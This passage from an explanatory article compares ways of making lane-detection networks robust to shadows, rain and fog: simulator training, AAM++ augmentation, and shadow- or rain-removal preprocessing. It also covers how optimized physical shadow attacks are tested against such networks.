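CARLA produced both the training images and the test images for the lane detectors, and this match can raise test scores. In a different experiment, Zhang and colleagues took LaneATT detectors trained on real photographs and trained them further on the simulated training images. The detectors' F1-scores on the LanEvil++ test images rose by 8.7 to 14.6 points, depending on the original dataset, but their scores on real test photographs fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

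This extra training included none of the benchmark's illusions, so most of the improvement probably came from the detectors getting used to CARLA's roads, colours and camera. The AAM++ comparison is fairer because the detectors with and without AAM++ had both trained in the simulator. It doesn't show whether a detector that has learned to ignore CARLA's shadows will also ignore real ones. The researchers had 1,400 real photographs of illusions from their earlier work, but the main article reports no result for AAM++ on them.

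For detectors trained in a simulator, 100 real images closed much of the gap with training on real data, as they had on CULane. They raised the F1-score from 91.6 to 94.2 percent on TuSimple's highway photographs, compared with 96.8 percent for training on TuSimple itself. On LLAMAS, another highway collection, the score rose from 89.2 to 92.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for training on real images. A developer could therefore use the simulator for rare lighting and keep some real photographs in the training data, though these tests covered ordinary highway images and not shadows in particular.

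### Removing shadows before detection

Instead of training the detector to cope with shadows, a developer can run a separate program that removes them first. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes the principle with the same brightness model, plus a factor A that is between 0 and 1 in the shade:

shaded image = A × illumination × reflectance

The program estimates A for each part of the image and divides that part's brightness by it. In the earlier example, shade leaves 0.2 of the light, so dividing by 0.2 brings shaded asphalt from 0.02 back to 0.10 and shaded paint from 0.10 back to 0.50.

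The difficulty is a sunlit gap inside the shadow, because it has a brightness of 0.10, exactly the same as shaded paint. If the program decides by brightness alone, it has to treat both in the same way:

| How the program treats bright strips in the shade | Sunlit gap | Shaded paint | Asphalt around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shaded, so it brightens them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| As sunlit, so it leaves them alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

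In the first case, the program makes a gap between two shadows look identical to a painted line. In the second, both the false line and the real one disappear. If the program also underestimates the shadow and restores the surrounding asphalt only to 0.05, both strips stay twice as bright as the road. That would fit the paper's explanation of why its strips of sunlight fool lane detectors. Programs that also use shape and context can do better than this simple model.

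Yoon and colleagues also object that shadow removal needs its own network and often its own labels, that any mistake in finding the shadow carries over into later steps, and that an imperfect repair can damage parts of the image that were fine. Augmentation requires extra work during training but doesn't add to the car's computing load.

The most direct comparison between cleaning up images and training on synthetic ones concerns weather rather than shadows. *HG-Lane* applied two rain-removal programs to its 200 real rain photographs before running CLRNet. The F1-scores were 74.8 and 74.9 percent, practically the same as without removal, while training on generated rain gave 77.6 percent. For fog, removal raised the score from 50.0 percent to at most 53.2, while training on generated fog raised it to 65.6. The removal programs took 4 to 11 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card,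 a noticeable share of the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames per second.

One likely reason is that rain removal erases streaks and drops but leaves the wet road as it is. The comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also trained CLRNet on images cleaned by the same programs, since a detector can have trouble with the traces that removal leaves behind.

### Conditions nobody included

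Augmentation prepares a network for the conditions its developers thought of, and sometimes for related ones. Zhang and colleagues tested AAM++ on simulated snow, blur, noise and image compression, none of which it had targeted. On several of these, LaneATT scored 1 to 2 points higher with AAM++ than with other methods.

Larger changes can still make a network fail. When Lian and colleagues moved the camera from behind the windshield to the car's door, the F1-score of a detector trained on CULane fell to almost zero. Adding training images that imitated the new viewpoint raised the score to 65 percent. The test came from a single daytime route that included shadows, but the camera position caused most of the failure, which synthetic shadows would not have fixed.

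A deliberate attacker searches for the cases that random augmentation missed. The search by Zhong and colleagues still found a harmful shadow for most signs after the network had been trained on random shadows. The published tests of AAM++ include no such search, so its gains don't show whether it resists an optimized patch or strip of sunlight. A manufacturer could run the existing shadow search on its finished network to see how many harmful shadows remain, which would take far less computation than repeating the search throughout training.
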